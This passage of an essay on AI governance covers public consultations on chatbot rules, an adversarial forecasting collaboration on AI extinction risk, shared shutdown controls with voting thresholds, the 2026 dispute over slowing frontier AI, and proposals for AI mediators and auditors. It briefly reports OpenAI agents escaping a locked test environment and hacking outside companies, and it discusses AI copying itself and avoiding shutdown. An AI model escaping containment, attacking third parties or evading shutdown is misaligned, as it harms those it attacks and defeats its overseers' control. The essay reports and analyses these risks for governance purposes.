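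OpenAI developed proposals from the disagreements in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns and tested whether new wording would bring the Spec closer to participants' rankings. In the other, a researcher read the responses and suggested changes. The researcher, but not the model, found that participants would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI did not ask participants whether they approved of the final proposals, and its internal reviewers decided which to adopt.

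OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) summarise OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content on any topic for a broad audience. Many participants also wanted the models to tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more work on safeguards.

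In a follow-up, *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (January 2026) scored possible answers using criteria that the earlier participants had rated or written, such as "Give a factual reply only". They then had 982 people, 685 of them from the original study, rank new answers. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60% of the time, so the criteria partly predicted what individuals wanted but left a lot unexplained.

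The study kept criteria that contradicted one another, which makes disagreements visible. It also produced a shorter list of at most four compatible criteria for each prompt, which Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge often reflects the dominant views. Participants never saw each other's criteria, so if one person noticed a danger that everyone else had missed, the others could not respond to it. On Polis, they could at least have voted on it. Hitzig and colleagues released the criteria as data for studying disagreement, not as rules for OpenAI's models.

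### Advice and authority

The Democracy Levels framework, which *Democratic AI is Possible* introduced, separates consultations by how much power they transfer from a company or government to a democratic process. It illustrates the levels with rules on how an AI system may persuade people:

| Level | Role of the democratic process | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | The company writes them alone. |
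| L1 | Informs | The public makes recommendations, and the company interprets them. |
| L2 | Specifies | The public writes the rules. The company applies them unless it changes or vetoes them under a procedure set in advance. |
| L3 | Binds | The company must apply the public's rules if this is feasible. |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a set condition occurs. |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes. |

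*Democratic AI is Possible* places Collective Constitutional AI at L1. It could have been L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's principles, and L3 if Anthropic had promised to adopt them. OpenAI's consultations also fit L1, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decisions.

Companies can give outsiders more authority than this. Meta's Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, which puts that part of its work at L4, although its members are not a representative sample of the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI aim to be representative, but they only inform the company's decisions.

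### Does consultation give the public fair representation?

Fair representation is benefit A in ARCHES, and these exercises arguably provide some of it. Without them, a developer's employees would decide alone how a chatbot should discuss abortion or politics with everyone who uses it. The samples included people who will never work for an AI company. Huang and colleagues also showed that a developer can train a model on the public's principles without making it noticeably less capable. This result should make demands for public input harder to dismiss, as Critch had hoped.

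Some supporters see a more direct connection to safety. *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, a post about the Meaning Alignment Institute's work, argues that what to align AI to is directly relevant to existential risk. *Democratic AI is Possible* suggests that public processes could ease races between developers, for instance by helping a developer signal benign intentions. The consultations by Anthropic and OpenAI did not test whether rivals would respond this way.

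Participants could not bind either company or stop it from training or releasing a model. Moats and Ganguly cite Marci Harris of Pop Vox, who argues that a process is not democratic unless it is binding and calls a non-binding one "market research". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presented collective alignment as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how its behaviour develops. The process may not achieve this, because OpenAI can reject its results.

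Fair representation also matters less for safety here than it does among institutions that share a system, because members of the public who feel ignored can stop using a chatbot but can hardly build a rival to it.

Giving participants more power would not always have made the models safer, though. In the dispute over tailored political content, OpenAI was more cautious than many of the people it consulted. Participants had ranked individual answers, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if campaigns used models to tailor content for millions of voters. OpenAI says it needs more deliberation and expert input before making more consequential changes. *Democratic AI is Possible* also warns that a binding process can lock in a bad decision if its participants are poorly informed. But if a company keeps the power to overrule careless public decisions, it can also overrule the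 public when the public is more careful than the company.

### Release, shutdown and catastrophic risk

Anthropic's consultation and OpenAI's collective alignment studies did not ask participants how much catastrophic risk they would accept, when a developer should release a model, or who should be able to shut one down. Moats and Ganguly describe no Democratic Inputs project that asked any of these questions. The prompts in OpenAI's studies covered subjects such as fairness, empathy, uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. The closest Anthropic's public constitution comes to these questions is a principle, inspired by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, that favours the response least likely to injure a human being or allow harm through inaction. The principle applies to what the chatbot does, not to whether Anthropic should release it.

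The methods also gave participants little opportunity to raise these questions. Huang and colleagues removed statements they could not turn into training principles, including one that the AI should report illegal activity. By the same standard, they would probably have removed a demand for independent safety tests before release. Someone ranking a chatbot's answers has even less opportunity to say that the chatbot should not be available.

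*Democratic AI is Possible* lists decisions that might suit a democratic process, including which safety thresholds a model must meet before release. The paper argues that the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision harms outsiders, when they cannot easily avoid the harm, and when the effects are large enough to justify the effort of sharing it. A decision that risks human extinction meets all three conditions.

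The public could set a limit on risk and leave specialists to estimate whether each model meets it. Suppose a citizens' assembly heard evidence and decided that no launch should carry more than a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. If specialists' estimates for a model ranged from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the limit alone would not settle whether to launch, so the assembly would also have to say what should happen when specialists disagree. It might require a delay until every specialist's estimate was below the limit.

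At L4, this assessment would begin automatically before each launch, and the developer would have to wait if the model failed. Someone outside the developer would need the power to enforce the delay, because otherwise the developer could withdraw its promise as soon as waiting became expensive.

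## Disputes among those who control or oversee powerful AI

Critch and Krueger had in mind the rival developers, governments and appointed overseers who already control powerful AI. A citizens' assembly would leave these parties out, even if it had the power to delay a launch. They spent much of 2026 arguing in public about how fast AI should advance and who should decide. No known report describes any of them using an AI mediator, facilitator or planning tool to settle the argument. They may have done so in private, since companies rarely publish how they prepare for a negotiation.

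The closest match to Direction 23, on disputes about facts, is an experiment in which people did the moderating.

### Eight weeks of argument about extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes a project in which opponents worked together to find out what would settle their dispute. For the project, which ran in April and May 2023, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100, and 11 who were sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in the field. The worried group were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

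Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls, with two human moderators. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median answer | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
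| Chance of a severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

The two groups moved slightly closer, but often for reasons outside the project. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

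Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction. In the terms of Aumann's theorem, the groups seemed to differ more in their priors than in the evidence they had, so more discussion would not necessarily have helped.

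The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would arrive by about 2030 and change their estimates the most. They needed such questions because humanity reaching 2100 safely would be weak evidence of which group was right. The sceptics gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the worried group gave it 80%, so it should shift the odds between the two views by a factor of only 1.25.

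One of the best cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The groups tended to have different cruxes. The worried group's best cruxes concerned alignment research, while the sceptics' concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. Relying on peers may be sensible, because those who change their minds have probably seen new evidence, but it could also be groupthink, and the institute could not separate the two.

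The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. It would be worth asking the same 22 people whether this changed their estimates.

An AI moderator might have closed more of the gap, because persuasive AI systems have shifted people's opinions considerably in a single conversation. But the goal of Direction 23 is truth, and nobody could have checked for years whether opinions had moved toward it. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, describes a similar project that used AI assistance in a dispute between scientists about how people perceive minority groups. Philip Tetlock,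 who studies forecasting, worked on both projects.

The two camps may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability. Many sceptics considered their own estimates worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity calls for the same response as a 25% chance. They could also agree on a rule that applies only under a certain condition, for instance that developers stop training if evaluators find that a model can evade shutdown. A sceptic who gives that finding a 2% chance could accept the rule because it would probably never halt training, while someone who gives it a 50% chance could support the rule because it may well be needed.

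### Sharing the off switch

*Coordinated Pausing* sets out four versions of such a rule for AI developers. In the first, a developer whose model shows dangerous capabilities pauses voluntarily, under public pressure. In the second, developers agree beforehand on when they will all pause. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and if one model fails, all the developers pause, which gives each a stake in its rivals' safety. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause.

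Under Direction 25, which ARCHES calls shareable execution control, engineers would build this kind of power into the AI system itself, giving each party control over some part of how the system runs. Critch and Krueger imagine an Alpha Institute that worries about the risks a Beta Institute might take with a new technology. Alpha gives Beta some direct control over Alpha's use of the technology, and Beta does the same in return. Critch and Krueger compare this to a hiring committee, which will usually reject a candidate if one member objects strongly enough.

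The simplest technical form of shared control is a program that runs only after several people have entered their passwords. A more general form is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly compute a result while each keeps its own data secret. Parties who distrust cryptography might prefer to split a trained model into physically separate components so that no party can run it alone. Critch and Krueger cite a 2018 method for doing this. They also mention federated learning, in which many computers train a shared model, but note that it gives no participant a special power to stop the process.

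ARCHES leaves open how many parties must agree to a shutdown. Suppose five overseers judge independently, and each has an 80% chance of noticing a real danger and a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month.

| Votes needed for a shutdown | Chance of stopping a dangerous system | Chance of a needless shutdown in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | Almost 0% |

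Requiring a unanimous vote to stop the system would make the committee much worse at stopping a danger than any one of its members. Letting any member stop it would catch nearly every danger, but the system would stop so often that the parties might go back to building their own systems, which Critch and Krueger call the main practical worry. Requiring two votes looks best here, but only because the overseers judge independently. If all five read the same reassuring safety report, they may all miss the same danger, and no voting rule would catch it.

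Critch and Krueger would limit abuse by giving these controls only to secure and trustworthy institutions and probably making the controls revocable. They also see the danger as an argument against building systems whose sudden shutdown would do widespread harm.

### The dispute over pace in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,224 by a later count (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace of AI progress deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools. They did not ask anyone to stop or pause (The Decoder, *Frontier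 AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). The letter was not binding, but in it people inside the industry requested something close to what ARCHES had asked researchers to start on six years earlier.

The signatories agreed that no company could accept the disadvantage of slowing down alone, which Axios compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race. Monitoring can change these payoffs, but a text that both companies endorse does not. Suppose a company that secretly races has a chance *v* of being caught in time, and its rival then races too. Cheating is then worth 4 − 3*v* on average, while keeping the agreement is worth 3, so keeping it is better when *v* is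 above one third.

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, summarises the three stages Amodei proposes: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between developers in the United States and other democracies, and eventually some coordination that includes China.

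Amodei's rivals mostly agreed with him. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported a slower pace, and Altman promised to give evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the evaluators, but did not want a handful of companies to control frontier AI. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives.

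The companies' leaders therefore had little need for a mediator to help them find common ground. Altman had even said that OpenAI helped shape the wording of the July letter. But the companies had no way to hold one another to a slower pace. Anthropic and OpenAI each made a promise about evaluators, but neither could enforce the other's. Evaluators with employee-like access may learn a great deal about a company's models, but that access doesn't give them the share of control that Direction 25 would require.

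People outside the companies disputed who should make these decisions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely want a slower race and also profit from one. President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to Alberto. Unlike the public consultations on chatbot behaviour, this dispute concerned the speed and control of the most powerful systems, but the public had no formal part in it.

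At the end of September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced that it had agreed with China on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Reuters reported that Washington called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel fits the part of collaborative governance that involves exchanging reliable information, but the announcement set no limit on what either country could build.

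On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding. It covers how each company supervises itself and mostly does not address the race between them.

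By December, Amodei had turned to legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses five principles that Amodei proposed for a law. Three cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. A fourth is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and the last is pacing the frontier. Such a law would bind unwilling companies, which none of the September promises could do.

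Governments had already shown that they could do this. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities, as Fortune reported. A single government imposed these constraints, the strongest of the year, on its own judgement. This may have made the public safer, but it is nearly the opposite of the shared control that ARCHES suggested could ease the pressure to race.

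### Proposals for AI negotiators and inspectors

Tools that might help rivals keep an agreement exist mainly as proposals. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that people worried about extinction should speed up the development of particular AI applications. These include automated negotiation, which could help companies and countries find alternatives to racing each other, and automated checks on whether parties are keeping to a treaty. Forethought has since said that this work informed a call for fellows by the Future of Life Foundation (*Research on how to navigate the transition*).

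Forethought's later piece, *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, describes how such tools might work. In automated negotiation, each party would explain its aims to an AI delegate. The delegates would negotiate through a neutral AI mediator, which would hear private information from all sides, look for a deal every party would accept, and send proposals back to the people. The delegates would check with the people they represent on important questions they couldn't answer confidently.

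For monitoring, one organisation would open its files to an AI auditor chosen jointly with its partner. The auditor would answer questions they had agreed on, report whether anyone had tried to mislead it, and then delete the files. This could raise *v* in the example above without revealing trade secrets to a rival. But a cheating company could show the auditor false records. Forethought suggests starting with a prototype that tries to tell a real environment from a fake one.

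Forethought considers AI facilitation of group decisions fairly feasible already, and cites DeepMind's mediator as an early version. Its sketch adds a step that the mediator lacks, identifying the people most likely to know something that would change the group's understanding. It is much less confident about high-stakes negotiation, which it says needs security that does not yet exist. One of its suggested pilots is a negotiation over the office thermostat, which is a sensible place to start but far removed from negotiating a treaty on AI. Forethought also expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses.

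### Why rivals might refuse a mediator

Companies would distrust a mediator that one of them had trained, and states would have even more reason to. China and the United States, for example, would be unlikely to confide in each other's models. They might accept a model that both could inspect, running on a computer that both could examine. Forethought proposes research on whether two parties can prove what code is running on a machine in the room with them. A successful proof would show that nobody had swapped the model, but it wouldn't show that the model was fair.

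Parties also have reasons to mislead a fair mediator. Suppose one company would accept a pause of up to 12 months and another wants at least 6. A mediator that splits the difference would propose 9. If the first company claims that its limit is 7 months, the proposal falls to 6.5. If only the second company exaggerates, claiming that it needs at least 8, the proposal rises to 10. If both exaggerate, the mediator finds no overlap and reports that no deal is possible, although both companies would have accepted any pause between 6 and 12 months. Forethought acknowledges that no design can remove this incentive completely without giving up many good deals, and aims for a design in which lying rarely helps.

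Keeping each company's limit secret is also difficult. Even if a mediator reveals only whether a deal is possible, a company could submit one offer after another and work out its rival's limit from the answers. If the limit is a whole number of months between 1 and 24, five well-chosen offers are enough to find it. The mediator would have to restrict the number of offers or make each one binding.

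Competition law may be the most immediate obstacle. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies fear antitrust scrutiny if they work together on safety. The paper also quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This resembles ARCHES's scenario of two rival teams combining. OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and a competition authority would also want to examine a merger between two leading developers.

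Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the industry's most valuable safety measure and the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. A confidential mediator could make those concerns worse, because competitors who use a secret system to agree to slow product development look much like a cartel to a regulator. Forethought itself warns that AI companies could use coordination tools to collude against the public. Giving the regulator access to the negotiations would reduce that danger but might make the companies less candid.

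The companies disagree about how serious the legal obstacle is. Amodei wanted antitrust waivers, while Altman said companies could start work on independent evaluation and shared standards without waiting for an exemption. Both could be right, since exchanging safety methods is legally much safer than agreeing to pause. Because this disagreement is factual, a moderator could refer both sides to an expert, as the workshop organiser in ARCHES did. Anthropic had already called on regulators to say which kinds of safety coordination they would allow.
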